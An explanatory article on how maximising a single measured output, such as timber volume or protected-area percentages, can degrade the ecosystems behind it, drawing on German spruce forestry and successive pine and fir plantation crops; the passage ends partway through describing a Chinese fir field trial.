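# Proxy optimisation in environmental management: how maximising one output can undermine the ecosystem that produces it

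## What does it mean to optimise a proxy in a managed ecosystem?

In environmental management, proxy optimisation means running a forest, a fishery or a stretch of farmland to raise one measured quantity that stands in for everything people want from it. Timber volume, tonnes of fish landed and hectares of tree cover are common choices. This often works for decades. But in some well-known cases, managers met their targets while degrading the soil, insect life or water supply that the measured quantity depended on.

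The usual illustration is a forester who counts only saleable wood. The forester sorts the trees in a sample plot into size classes, looks up the volume of a standard tree in each class, and scales up by area and price to calculate the revenue of the whole forest. State foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed this method in the late eighteenth century. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott listed what it left out: leaves for fodder and thatch, fruit, twigs for fencing and kindling, bark and roots for medicines and tanning, and sap for resin. It also left out most plants, nearly all the animals, and the grazing, trapping and charcoal-making in the forest.

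Some of these things, such as gathering medicinal bark, mattered only to the villagers, but others affected how well the timber grew. Fallen branches and dead standing trees house insects, birds and mammals, which help build the soil for the next trees. Clearing this dead wood makes felling easier and doesn't reduce this year's timber count, but it may reduce later ones.

### Services, stocks and flows

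Ecologists call the benefits that people draw from an ecosystem *ecosystem services*. The best-known classification comes from the *MA Conceptual Framework* (2005), part of a worldwide scientific review called the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. Provisioning services are products, such as timber, fish and fresh water. Regulating services come from processes that keep conditions within bounds, as when a wetland holds back flood water. Cultural services are non-material, such as the use of a grove for worship. Supporting services, such as soil formation and nutrient cycling, are needed for all the others. IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, has since replaced the scheme in its own assessments because many services fit several classes. Food, for example, is a product that also has cultural importance in many societies.

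That overlap does little harm when the question is what sustains a particular product. The *target output* is the one product or score that a manager tries to raise. A *supporting process* is any ecological process that the target output depends on, and usually nobody measures it. The term is broader than the Assessment's class of supporting services. For an apple grower, natural pest control is a supporting process, although the Assessment classes it as a regulating service.

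The United Nations standard for ecosystem accounting, whose core chapters the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 2021, has a tighter definition. It defines services as the ecosystem's *contributions* to benefits, rather than the benefits themselves. Sawn timber, for example, is a benefit that also takes labour and machinery to produce; the forest's contribution is growing the wood. An earlier UN guide, *An Introduction to Ecosystem Accounting*, describes a forest whose deep soil filters rainfall before it reaches the rivers, so a town downstream gets cleaner water and spends less on treating it. The town's accountants can see the saving in its bills, but soil depth has to be measured on site.

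The accounting distinction between stocks and flows explains how output can rise while its source shrinks. A *stock* is what has accumulated, such as standing wood or fish biomass. A *flow* is what people take, or nature adds, in a year. In an invented example, a forest holds 10,000 cubic metres of wood and grows by 200 a year. Its owner could cut 200 a year indefinitely. Cutting 500 would raise output two and a half times but use up the forest in about 33 years, or sooner, since fewer trees add less wood. In the UN guide's extreme example, a country that felled all its forests in one year would raise its gross domestic product.

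Foresters understood that trap early, and "sustained yield" became a guiding principle of German forest science. Their tables balanced the cut against the growth. But growth also depends on stocks the tables left out, such as the nutrients and organic matter in the soil, so a manager can keep the measured stock in balance while depleting an unmeasured one. If each harvest removes slightly more nutrient than weathering and litter put back, the wood account balances every year until growth itself slows down.

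Two more terms describe how such a decline can become abrupt. *Resilience* is the size of disturbance (a storm, a fire, an insect outbreak) that a system can absorb and still return to the same way of functioning. A *threshold* is a level of some stock or pressure beyond which the system shifts to another state and does not readily return. For example, a lake can take in a little more fertiliser every year with no visible change, then turn murky and stay murky even after farmers use less.

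### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is a measured quantity that managers, or software, pursue in place of what they ultimately want. To halt the loss of biodiversity, governments agreed in 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity to protect at least 17% of land and 10% of the sea by 2020, in networks that were also to be well managed, well connected and representative of the world's ecosystems. Barnes, Glew and colleagues point out in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* that most of the effort went into the percentages. By the time they wrote, at least 40% of nations had designated 17% of their land. Yet more than a quarter of the world's land ecoregions, and half of the marine ones, had less than 5% of their area under protection, and representation had improved no more than if governments had sited the new parks at random. This happened because governments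 that need more hectares can get them most cheaply where nobody wants to farm, log or fish, and protection changes least in those places. Barnes and colleagues compare this to judging a health service by its number of beds, without checking whether it has doctors or whether its patients survive.

When maximising a proxy undermines the ecosystem it is meant to represent, this is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the law in software that learns from rewards, in which pursuing the proxy helps the true goal at first but harms it past a certain point. Some measures are poor even before they become targets. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher,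 2025) makes this criticism of the number of species in an area, which conservation scientists use widely although it carries no information on whether those species will persist. *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (Newton, 2011) warns that the Red List Index, a measure of extinction risk, may lose the information that made it useful once it becomes a policy target.

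The protected-area case differs from the forester's because governments could keep meeting the area target while wildlife declined, without the decline reducing the area protected. Timber depends on the ecosystem it grows in, so damage to that ecosystem can reduce the harvest. Goodhart's law covers both cases, so it is too broad to identify those in which pursuing an output destroys it.

### A three-part test

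A managed ecosystem is a case of self-undermining optimisation only if all of the following hold:

1. **Target met.** The managers did raise the target output, or held it at the level they wanted, for some time.
2. **Process degraded.** An ecological process that they were not measuring got worse under that management.
3. **Dependence.** The target output depended on that process.

A case counts as proxy optimisation only if the target was met. This excludes plain failures, such as a planting scheme whose seedlings died in the first summer. Evidence of degradation has to come from someone other than the manager, often decades later. It often relies on comparison with land under different management, because nobody recorded the ecosystem's original condition.

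Dependence is usually the hardest condition to establish, and the one writers on the subject most often skip. If a second crop of trees grows more slowly than the first, the cause could be poorer soil, a run of dry decades or a different source of seed. Indonesia's pilot peatland accounts, summarised in the UN guide, show that people converted 52% of the peat forest in Sumatra and Kalimantan to other uses between 1990 and 2014. Palm oil output, the target, rose substantially, while unpriced carbon stocks fell by 31% and net carbon emissions rose by 74%. But the figures give no sign that losing the carbon reduced the plantations' palm oil output. Everyone shares the damage through the atmosphere. Depending on the price put on carbon, that damage may outweigh the whole value of the crop, so the loss is serious, but it is not self-undermining.

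### Accepted trade-offs and unregulated commons

Two other situations cause similar damage. One is a trade-off that somebody accepts knowingly. A country that turns forest into farmland gets more food but less clean water, less timber and weaker protection against floods. According to the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, demand has grown so much that such trade-offs are now "the rule". If a ministry weighs the floods against the harvests and clears the land anyway, it may have decided badly, but it was not misled by a proxy. The cases differ in whether the decision-makers considered the loss, which is often unclear. The villagers around a German state forest knew what they got from it, but the revenue tables had no place for that knowledge.

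The other is the overuse of a resource that nobody controls. On an open fishing ground, each crew takes what it can, nobody limits the total catch or has a target to meet, and the stock declines. The remedy is some form of control, whereas in a self-undermining case managers already have plenty of control but use it to maximise the wrong quantity. The same place can go from one condition to the other. Scott reports that planned and unplanned felling had badly degraded many of Germany's old oak and beech forests before the new forestry arrived, and that officials feared a wood shortage. Counting and planting trees were partly a remedy for these problems.

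Owners who share a resource can still control its use. The Assessment notes that some villages in India keep "spirit sanctuaries" in a nearly natural state, even where a strict cost-benefit calculation might favour ploughing them up.

### Three kinds of loss

When a supporting process does degrade, average output may fall as a slow-changing stock runs down. In forestry, one *rotation*, the full cycle from planting to final felling, can last eighty years, so a forester who waits for a poor second crop as evidence of decline may wait most of a century.

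Output can also stay steady while the risk of sudden loss rises. In another invented example, two plantations have equal yields. Each stand in the first has a 1% chance per year of being flattened by a storm. In the second, where the trees are all of a single species and age, the chance is 2%. A stand's chance of surviving ten years is 90% in the first plantation and 82% in the second, and a manager with a few stands and a ten-year record could not detect the difference. Over an eighty-year rotation, the chances are 45% and 20%. The records come mostly from good years, and average yield in those years does not reflect this difference in risk.

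Output may also hold, with no added risk, while other people lose a service. German peasants lost grazing, food and medicines when spruce replaced the mixed woods, and they would have lost them even if the spruce had kept thriving. This kind of loss does not meet the dependence condition, but it is still worth recording, partly because it tends to fall on people who cannot buy a substitute. A town can pay for water treatment, but a poor household that loses its fishing ground may have no other source of protein. Markets do not reliably correct such losses. The Assessment notes that a forest owner can sell logs but has had few ways to charge distant people for the carbon that the standing trees hold.

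One forest can suffer all of these problems, and Scott's account of Germany includes them all, but they need different evidence. For example, a record of growth over several rotations provides evidence about average output but almost none about storm damage.

### Why some simplification is unavoidable

Managers still need proxies. Scott concedes that "some level of abstraction is necessary for virtually all forms of analysis", and the foresters' tables were the only way for one office to get a view of a whole forest. The UN accounting standard is much broader, with a reference list of 33 ecosystem services, but its compilers warn that it still leaves out the value of an ecosystem's mere existence and most of its spiritual meaning. Longer lists also cost more to fill in. Barnes and colleagues, who want governments to abandon area targets, grant that a percentage is cheap to measure, easy to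 compare between countries and good at getting politicians to act, while changes in wildlife populations take years to show up and few agencies can afford to track them.

Scott argues that state forestry was peculiar for its narrow view of the forest and, above all, for the state's power to rebuild the forest to match that view. While foresters only tallied the timber, the undergrowth stayed. Then they began to plant to suit the tally, in straight rows of trees of one species and age, and cleared the underbrush and dead wood, which earned nothing and got in the way of felling.

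## What happened in Germany's planted spruce forests?

Before scientific forestry, officials planned harvests in German state forests by area. If they expected trees to take eighty years to mature, they divided the forest into eighty roughly equal plots and felled one each year, assuming that equal plots would yield equal amounts of wood. Maps were poor and the most valuable trees were unevenly distributed, so yields varied too much to forecast revenue. The method that replaced this, which Scott dates to between about 1765 and 1800, estimated the amount of wood by counting trees.

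### From counting trees to planting them

Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt, on a carefully surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could calculate how many trees there were of each size by subtracting the nails left over.

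Mathematicians calculated the volume of each standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, using the formula for a cone and checked the results against the wood in real trees. In an invented example, the assistants use 300 nails for small trees and 50 for large ones on one hectare, and the standard trees contain 0.2 and 2 cubic metres of wood respectively. The hectare then holds 60 + 100 = 160 cubic metres, and a forest of 1,000 similar hectares holds 160,000.

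Yield tables listed how much wood a normally growing stand should contain at each age. A forester could look up how much a young stand would hold in twenty years and set the annual cut accordingly. The aim was to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood".

An old forest of mixed species and ages fitted such tables badly. Replanting it with trees of one species and age "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality", in the words of the historian Henry Lowood, whom Scott quotes. It also let inexperienced crews follow written rules, gave merchants logs of uniform size, and let foresters test the effect of weeding or fertiliser, because so little else varied between stands. The plan never worked completely, because fires and storms broke up the pattern and people living nearby kept grazing animals and taking firewood there.

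Foresters usually chose Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and has valuable wood. They first planted it to restore overused woodland, but the first crop earned so much that few of them tried to bring back the mixed forest. Domestic wood supply stopped falling and rotations became shorter. By the end of the nineteenth century, foresters in many other countries had adopted the German model. The managers had therefore met their target, which is the first condition of the three-part test.

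### Did later crops grow worse?

Scott's case that Germany's spruce plantations undermined the ecosystem they depended on rests largely on a passage from the German forester Richard Plochmann. Plochmann writes that many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but declined strikingly in the second because the nutrient cycle broke down. He calls a drop of "one or two site classes" (rankings of ground by how well trees grow on it) over two or three generations of pure spruce a well-known fact, and puts the production loss at 20 to 30 percent. On land that had produced 800 cubic metres of wood in a rotation, the loss would be 160 to 240 cubic metres.

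Scott attributes the drop to the unmeasured depletion of the soil. The first spruce crop had drawn on soil that built up under the old mixed forest. Foresters noticed some of the damage and tried to repair it under the name of "forest hygiene", while continuing to plant spruce. They put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees, brought back several species of spider, and started ant colonies for local schoolchildren to look after.

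Scott quotes Plochmann's figure without the plots, dates or regions behind it. The explanation also fits some of the land poorly. Scott himself writes that heavy felling had degraded many of the old forests before the spruce was planted. The Thünen-Institut, a federal research institute, similarly writes in *Der Wald in Deutschland*, its brochure on the latest national forest inventory, that the land that needed planting in past centuries was often heath or ruined woodland. A first crop on heath had little rich forest soil to use up, so if the second crop there grew badly, the cause was probably something else.

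The forester Julian Evans reviewed the evidence in *Evidence of productivity changes*, written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. He reports that the first serious signs of decline appeared in spruce in Saxony in the 1920s, but that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. When he wrote, around 2000, forests in Europe were generally growing faster than fifty years earlier.

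Evans acknowledges that the evidence is limited. Forest owners rarely keep records across rotations, measuring conventions change, and people lose track of where the sample plots were. He also suspects that the older literature is biased towards finding decline, because researchers mostly compared rotations where people were already worried about yields. That could explain how Plochmann saw decline "frequently" without it being general.

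The best German measurements come from experimental plots that foresters have surveyed repeatedly since 1870. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) uses data from 36 plots of Norway spruce and 22 of European beech. All were even-aged stands of a single species, like the forests Scott describes. They were dense, and foresters had thinned them only moderately at most, so changes in management could not explain a trend in growth.

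Older stands differ from young ones whatever the conditions, so the researchers had to separate the effect of age from that of the date. They fitted equations of this form:

Y = b₀ + b₁·A + b₂·year + b₃·(A × year) + location and plot effects + error

Y is the quantity of interest, such as yearly growth in wood volume, and A is the age of the stand (the model uses logarithms for some quantities). If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a 50-year-old stand in 2000 grows the same as a 50-year-old stand did in 1960. If either is not zero, growing conditions have changed.

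Growing conditions improved between 1960 and 2000. The average 75-year-old spruce added 32% more wood a year in 2000 than in 1960, but growth of the whole stand rose by 10% because faster-growing trees crowd each other out sooner, leaving 17% fewer trees per hectare (1.32 × 0.83 ≈ 1.10). The researchers fitted the spruce equations only to stands up to 60 years old, so the figures for age 75 are extrapolations.

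These results count against a general collapse in growth. They don't settle whether the soil got worse, because the equations have a term for the year but none for whether a stand is the first, second or third crop on its site. Growth could rise overall even if worsening soil was slowly reducing it. If a 25% loss built up evenly over 200 years, only about 5% would occur between 1960 and 2000, and a 16% boost from other causes would turn that into a 10% gain (0.95 × 1.16 ≈ 1.10).

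There was no shortage of outside boosts:

- **Nitrogen.** The nitrogen that reaches Central European land from the air, partly in rain, rose from about 2.5 kilograms per hectare a year in 1900 to more than 9 in the 2000s. In effect, the forests received free fertiliser.
- **Carbon dioxide.** The concentration in the air, which plants use to make sugars, went from 295 to about 390 parts per million between 1900 and 2010.
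- **Warmth.** Germany warmed by about 1°C in the twentieth century, and at four long-running weather stations the growing season became 22 days longer.
- **The end of litter raking.** Country people used to collect fallen leaves and needles from the forest floor, mostly as bedding for livestock, and the nutrients went with them. Evans lists the end of this practice among the reasons for faster growth. Raking may also have caused some of the earlier poor growth that people blamed on spruce.

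Evans adds better planting stock, but on many of the German plots successive stands had the same genetic origin, so breeding explains little there.

Pretzsch and colleagues tried to separate some of these influences with a computer model of tree growth. When they replaced the climate of 1901–1930 with that of 1981–2010 and changed nothing else, the simulated stands held less wood, particularly the spruce. Growth exceeded its old level only when they also raised carbon dioxide and nitrogen. This result is somewhat at odds with their summary, which credits mainly higher temperatures and longer seasons. If the model is right, spruce growth now depends on conditions outside the forester's control, and it might have been slower with less air pollution.

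The beech plots offer a rough comparison. Growth in beech stands sped up by 30% over the same forty years, three times as much as in spruce. Declining soil under the spruce could explain the gap, but so could the plots' different regions or a difference in how the two species respond to warmth, which is closer to the view of Pretzsch and colleagues. Repeated soil measurements under successive crops would help most. Plochmann may well have been right about the stands he knew, but his figure of 20 to 30% should not be applied to German spruce in general.

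### What "Waldsterben" referred to

The word *Waldsterben* ("forest death") belongs to the 1980s debate about air pollution, although Scott writes that it entered German to describe the worst of the failing monocultures. Pretzsch and colleagues, for example, cite a 1990 paper, *Waldsterben: forest decline in West Germany*, when they discuss where acid rain did its damage.

That damage was real and extensive in the middle and upper parts of Germany's low mountain ranges. According to the Thünen-Institut, it mainly affected spruce and silver fir. The government responded by cutting emissions, and sulphur dioxide fell from 5.5 million tonnes in 1990 to 0.25 million in 2022. Foresters limed the acidified soils and planted more broadleaved trees. Meanwhile, stand growth on the experimental plots kept rising, probably because most of them lay below the heights where acid rain was worst.

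People used the word Waldsterben ("forest death") for damage they blamed on smoke from power stations and factories, so the word is poor evidence that spruce monocultures had exhausted their soil. Many of the dying trees did stand in spruce plantations, though, and planting so much spruce may have made the pollution damage worse.

### The dieback since 2018

Pretzsch and colleagues also left out plots that storms or bark beetles had hit, so the results don't measure the risk of losing an entire stand, a limitation that matters more for what came next.

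In January 2018, Storm Friederike brought down about 11 million cubic metres of timber. Drought followed from 2018 to 2021, along with a mass outbreak of bark beetles.

The European spruce bark beetle breeds under the bark, where its larvae cut the tissue that carries sugars down the trunk. A healthy spruce can drown the first attackers in resin. Trees felled by the storm could not do this, so the beetles could multiply in them. The drought weakened the trees still standing, because a spruce short of water produces less resin. Warm summers also let the beetles produce more generations. Once there are enough beetles, they can kill healthy trees too.

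Drought can quickly turn a fading beetle outbreak into a growing one. Suppose, for illustration, that in a normal year the beetles from each killed spruce kill 0.9 others, so the outbreak fades. If drought raises that number to 1.5 and the beetles breed twice each summer, then after three years the sixth generation kills about eleven trees for each one killed at the start (1.5⁶ ≈ 11). In a pure spruce stand, the beetles also always have another suitable tree nearby.

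The figures for the losses come from the Fourth National Forest Inventory, a much larger successor to Beckmann's sample plot. In 2021 and 2022, about 100 teams measured some 521,000 trees at nearly 80,000 points across Germany. They also recorded about 150 characteristics of the forest, including the dead wood that earlier foresters cleared away.

Since the previous inventory in 2012, spruce had lost 461,000 hectares, about 17% of its area, and pine had replaced it as the most common tree. The volume of standing spruce fell by 190 million cubic metres. Most other species gained:

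| Species | Change in standing wood, 2012–2022 (million m³) | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spruce | −189.9 | −16 |
| Ash | −11.7 | −16 |
| Pine | +23.6 | +3 |
| Beech | +46.5 | +7 |
| Oak | +48.1 | +14 |
| Douglas fir | +22.7 | +32 |

(The official summaries also give a fall of 220 million cubic metres, or 18.2%, since 2017 for all species together. That percentage can't be right for the whole forest, which holds 3.7 billion cubic metres, though it roughly fits spruce alone.)

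Some regions lost far more than the average. North Rhine-Westphalia lost 52% of its 2012 spruce volume and Saxony-Anhalt lost 74%. At the peak in 2020, German foresters cut 60 million cubic metres of damaged timber, nearly three quarters of that year's total harvest, and the glut pushed down prices.

Yet the average harvest over the decade hardly changed, at 72.6 million cubic metres a year against 75.7 million in the decade before, because foresters sold most of the dead trees. Anyone tracking only the harvest would have missed how much the stock was shrinking. The effect on future supply is clearer in the growth rate, which the Thünen-Institut puts 16% lower than in 2012 and Riedel (2024), in *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory*, puts about 20% lower. Both attribute the decline to the loss of fast-growing spruce, the ageing of the forest and the drought.

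### From carbon sink to carbon source

The dieback also caused the forest to release more carbon than it absorbed between 2017 and 2022. The living trees lost 41.5 million tonnes of carbon, about 3% of what they held, while dead wood gained 11.3 million tonnes. Changes in the soil did not make up the difference. Excluding soil, the net loss was about 30 million tonnes of carbon, equivalent to some 22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

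Until the new inventory was ready, government experts based official estimates on a 2017 survey, carrying its results forward and adjusting for each year's harvest. According to the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency, these estimates showed living trees absorbing about 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 2018 to 2022. The new inventory implies that the trees were losing carbon equivalent to about 30 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The estimation method could produce this difference of some 60 million tonnes a year without anyone falsifying data.

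The Öko-Institut, an environmental research organisation, had warned of the problem before the inventory came out. Its own forest model included yearly data on damage. The model's results were close to the official calculation in years with little disturbance but diverged from it in years of heavy disturbance, so the official method was least reliable when the forest was changing fastest.

### The newest surveys

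Tree mortality has since fallen. In Lower Saxony, the state agriculture ministry's *Waldzustandsbericht Niedersachsen 2025* reports that 0.23% of trees of all species died, barely above the long-term average. In neighbouring Saxony-Anhalt, Klinck and Paar (2025) report a sharp drop to 0.42%. Both states still have many badly damaged trees, and in Saxony-Anhalt these include oak and beech as well as spruce.

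In May 2026, the federal agriculture ministry published the national forest survey for 2025 with the headline that the forest had stabilised. Fewer trees had died than in the previous year, despite worse weather. But the ministry conceded that the forest had not recovered from the drought of 2018 to 2020 and that only one tree in five was healthy. In *Man sieht den Wald ohne Bäume nicht*, an article in the left-wing newspaper *junge Welt*, Uhlmann (2026) reports that opposition politicians and environmental groups accused the ministry of glossing over the results.

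A fall in spruce deaths is encouraging but hard to interpret. The remaining trees may be coping better, or those in the most exposed places may already be gone.

### Was uniformity to blame?

Drought explains the timing of the spruce losses. It also damaged beech and oak, and serious damage to beech became visible only after the inventory teams had finished. Ash, which usually grows in mixed woodland, declined as steeply as spruce because of a fungal disease, so mixed forests can evidently lose a species too.

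Still, the same ten years left Germany with more beech and oak and much less spruce, so the weather cannot fully explain the spruce losses. Another part of the explanation is where people had planted it. Norway spruce is native to cool mountain areas, and foresters planted it far beyond them. According to the state of Saxony, spruce has nearly vanished from its lowlands and loess hills where water is scarce. Large areas also died in upland ranges such as the Harz, although even there spruce grows naturally only on the higher ground. A mixed stand on a site too dry for spruce might still have lost its spruce.

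The effect of uniformity is harder to isolate. The ideal test would compare pure and mixed spruce stands of similar age, on similar soil, through the same drought, but the inventory's national totals don't allow that. Based on the inventory, Riedel also counts 75% of Germany's spruce forest as mixed rather than monoculture, although the mixed category includes stands with only a small share of other trees.

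Uniform *age* had clearer effects. The Thünen-Institut reports that many of the dead stands were middle-aged, when conifers grow fastest, and that the dieback left less bare ground than foresters had feared. This was partly because younger trees were already growing under the old ones in many places and could replace them. A single-layered stand has no younger trees to do this. Large stocks of timber also add risk, especially in spruce-rich forests, where more standing wood means more storm damage. This is a problem for managers whose success depends on how much wood is standing.

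Not all of this uniformity came from the pursuit of timber. Fighting in the Second World War and fellings for reparations afterwards stripped large areas, which foresters replanted in the 1950s and 1960s. Spruce and pine are among the few species that cope well on open, cleared ground, and their seedlings were plentiful. The replanting produced large blocks of similar trees, now 60 to 80 years old. The foresters Scott describes had made such plantations normal, but the postwar planters also needed to cover bare hillsides.

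Drought and poor siting probably had the most influence on which trees died, while uniformity helped the beetles spread and slowed recovery. Uniformity's contribution in cubic metres remains unknown.

### Which kind of loss was it?

The case best fits the second of the three outcomes, in which output stays high while the risk of sudden loss rises. A lasting fall in average growth has not been proven. In the latest inventory period, spruce still grew by 13.0 cubic metres per hectare a year, compared with 8.7 for beech and 8.1 for pine.

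Those numbers also suggest that the old foresters' choice of spruce was reasonable. If beech would have grown at its national average on the same land, spruce could lose a third of its output and still match it (8.7 ÷ 13.0 ≈ 0.67). Foresters also sold most of the wood from the dead trees. This comparison favours spruce because it ignores the low prices during a glut, the cost of replanting and the possibility that spruce grew on better sites. But it shows why maximising timber with spruce could look sensible even to someone who knew about the storms and beetles, particularly before the climate warmed.

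The sum also leaves out losses to people who did not own the forests: the villagers' lost grazing and the effects of the carbon released since 2017.

The timber is also still at risk. In many places the next forest is already growing beneath the old one, and Bauhus (2025) reports in conference slides on the inventory that about half of the young growth under spruce is spruce again.

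## Do repeated single-species crops exhaust the land?

Few people have compared successive crops of slow-growing spruce on the same ground. Pines and eucalypts in warmer countries are ready to harvest in roughly six to thirty years, and foresters there have measured second, third and even fourth crops. Their results provide evidence on whether repeatedly growing one species exhausts the soil, which the German plots left unresolved.

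### A harvest that draws on an unmeasured stock

A small model shows how this could happen and why managers might not notice. Its numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real forest. S is a stock of soil fertility that starts at 100, and h is the harvesting intensity, from 0 (no harvest) to 1 (managers take all they can). Each year:

change in S = 0.05·S·(1 − S/100) − 0.08·h·S

yield = h·S

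The term before the minus sign is the amount the soil rebuilds, and the term after it is the amount the harvest removes. The two are equal when S = 100·(1 − 1.6h), which gives a steady yield of 100·h·(1 − 1.6h). That yield peaks at 15.6 a year, when h = 0.3125 and the stock is at half its original level. If h is above 0.625, the harvest removes more than the soil rebuilds, and the stock runs down to zero.

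Here is the best steady plan (h = 0.3125) beside the plan of taking everything (h = 1):

| Year | Yearly yield, h = 0.3125 | Yearly yield, h = 1 | Total so far, h = 0.3125 | Total so far, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 100.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25.6 | 51.7 | 281 | 718 |
| 30 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 734 | 1,375 |
| 50 | 18.2 | 9.7 | 1,118 | 1,661 |
| 95 | 16.4 | 2.3 | 1,888 | 1,888 |
| 150 | 15.8 | 0.4 | 2,770 | 1,948 |

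Taking everything gives more wood each year than the steady plan for about thirty years, and more in total for about 95 years. Yields fall at first under both plans because both begin with a full stock, so a manager couldn't tell from an early decline that the soil would eventually be ruined. An owner who prefers income now may not care even if they knew. If wood loses 3% of its value for each year of waiting, then counting all future years, taking everything is worth about 1,140 units today and the steady plan about 740.

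The collapse to zero depends on assuming that badly depleted soil rebuilds more slowly. This is plausible for organic matter, because weak plants return less litter, but rock releases minerals at much the same rate however little the soil holds. If the soil instead gained a fixed 1.25 units a year, heavy harvesting would shrink the stock without emptying it, and yield would settle at 15.6 (1.25 ÷ 0.08) for all but the lightest harvests.

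In the world's oldest crop experiment, researchers at Rothamsted in England have grown wheat on Broadbalk Field since 1843. Evans reports in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that the plots without fertiliser have kept giving low but stable yields. Repeated cropping could therefore leave land permanently poorer without making it useless.

### How much a tree crop removes

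Trees take less from the soil than most food crops do. In *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, Evans cites pine plantations in Tanzania that removed 40 kilograms of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus per hectare each year, about a third of what maize removes and less than a tenth of the soil's store. At Jari, in the Brazilian Amazon, eucalypts took up more nutrients than the soil had left to supply.

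These calculations can mislead because nobody knows exactly which nutrients a tree can reach. Evans notes that several researchers had used similar calculations to predict calcium shortages, yet trees kept growing on soils where standard tests found almost no calcium.

Nutrient loss also depends on which parts of the tree people remove. According to FAO's *Productivity changes and sustainability of radiata pine plantation forests*, the stem makes up 80–90% of a radiata pine's dry weight above ground but holds only 45–60% of its phosphorus. Removing the branches and needles as well adds at most a quarter to the harvested weight but roughly doubles the phosphorus loss, which a manager who counts only tonnes will miss.

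Two New Zealand sites in the same chapter show how much the soil can change the outcome. On sand dunes, weathering and other inputs supplied about 1.3 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare a year. Harvesting stems removed 0.9 kilograms, which these inputs could replace, but harvesting whole trees removed 1.6. The soil's 516 kilograms of available phosphorus could cover that shortfall for more than a thousand years. On pumice soil, harvesting whole trees removed 2.3 kilograms a year, weathering supplied between 0.5 and 2, and the available stock was only 60. At the low end of the weathering estimate, that stock would last little more than one 29-year rotation.

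According to the chapter, felling radiata pine for sawn timber depletes the soil slightly or not at all on most sites. The risk rises where the soil's reserves are low, rotations are very short, or crews remove whole trees or the litter.

### South Australia's second crop, and Swaziland's third

Radiata pine comes from California, and foresters have planted it widely in the southern hemisphere. In the early 1960s, South Australian foresters found that second crops of the pine were growing about 30% less wood than the first in most of the state's forests. The finding alarmed the industry and started a great deal of research.

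By about 1990 the researchers had an explanation. After felling, crews had burned the *slash* (the branches and tops left on the ground) or pushed it into long heaps, which removed much of the soil's organic matter. Grasses then invaded and competed with the young pines. In experiments, keeping the organic matter, disturbing the ground less and controlling weeds largely solved the problem. With these changes and better-bred trees, second and third crops grew substantially better than the first. More recently, the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Analysis of plantation productivity* found that softwood growth rates had held steady or risen moderately over fifteen years, with the strongest increases in south-eastern radiata pine.

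This is a better example of self-undermining management than German spruce. The first crop met its target, the clearing methods wasted organic matter, and growth recovered after foresters stopped wasting it. That recovery is good evidence that the timber depended on the organic matter they had been burning. But foresters also changed the weeding and the seedlings, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to organic matter alone.

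The Australian reports prompted Evans to begin measuring pines in Swaziland (now Eswatini) in 1968. The Usutu forest covered about 62,000 hectares, all managed intensively for pulpwood. Crews felled large blocks every 15 to 17 years and replanted with the same species, without thinning or fertiliser. Evans measured successive crops on a network of plots across the forest for 32 years. His review for the FAO compares wood volumes at 13 to 14 years of age:

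| Soil | Plots | Second crop (m³/ha) | Third crop (m³/ha) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite and gneiss | 38 | 294 | 326 | +11.0% |
| Mainly gabbro | 11 | 244 | 255 | +4.5% |

The gain on granite soils fell just short of statistical significance, and the gain on gabbro could easily have been due to chance. Neither group shows a decline, although a severe drought from 1989 to 1992 should have slowed the third crop's growth.

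The gabbro soils, which cover about 13% of the forest, weather slowly and contain little phosphate. In an earlier set of ten plots there, volume appears to have fallen from about 301 cubic metres in the first crop to 248 in the second, a loss of about 18%. Evans had to reconstruct the first-crop figures and thinks they are slightly too high. Still, the fixed-supply version of the model would produce this pattern of a drop followed by a level stretch, though three crops are too few to confirm it.

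Breeding may have helped the third crop a little. Evans wrote in 1997 that the trees had not been improved between rotations, but he accepted in a later review that some third-crop trees were probably genetically better. *Growth rates over four rotations of pine in Swaziland* covers a fourth crop, which was 6–10% taller at five to six years old than any before it, probably because of breeding.

Usutu is the strongest evidence that growing a single species does not by itself exhaust the land. Its managers used the same short cycle and clear-felling that critics blame for decline elsewhere, but they left the logging debris scattered on the ground and planted through it.

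### The decline of Chinese fir

Chinese fir is the main timber tree of subtropical China, and its plantations covered about 6 million hectares when Evans wrote. In some of the reports he cites, the second crop yielded about 10% less than the first, and the third up to 40% less than the second. At worst, a site that first produced 100 cubic metres would produce about 90 and then 54. In another report, volume was 26% lower in the second crop than in the first.

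Chinese fir mostly supplies small poles, but people also use the foliage, bark and sometimes roots. Evans saw crews strip sites of nearly all organic matter and till the soil intensively, which encouraged grass and bamboo. He quotes the Chinese researchers Ding and Chen, who blamed the problem mainly on nutrient loss and erosion after slash burning, "not Chinese fir itself". They recommended adding phosphorus and, above all, ending the burning.

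The evidence for the size of the decline is weaker than the number of reports suggests. He, Fan and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of site management treatments on growth of six-year-old, second-rotation Chinese fir*, point out that most comparisons came from temporary plots. They set up a randomised trial in Fujian province, on land where a 29-year-old first crop had just been felled. In each of four blocks, they assigned these treatments to five plots at random:

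- remove all organic matter above ground, including litter
- remove whole trees
- remove only the stems and bark
- remove only the stems and bark, then add the slash from the whole-tree plots
- remove only the stems and bark, then burn the slash

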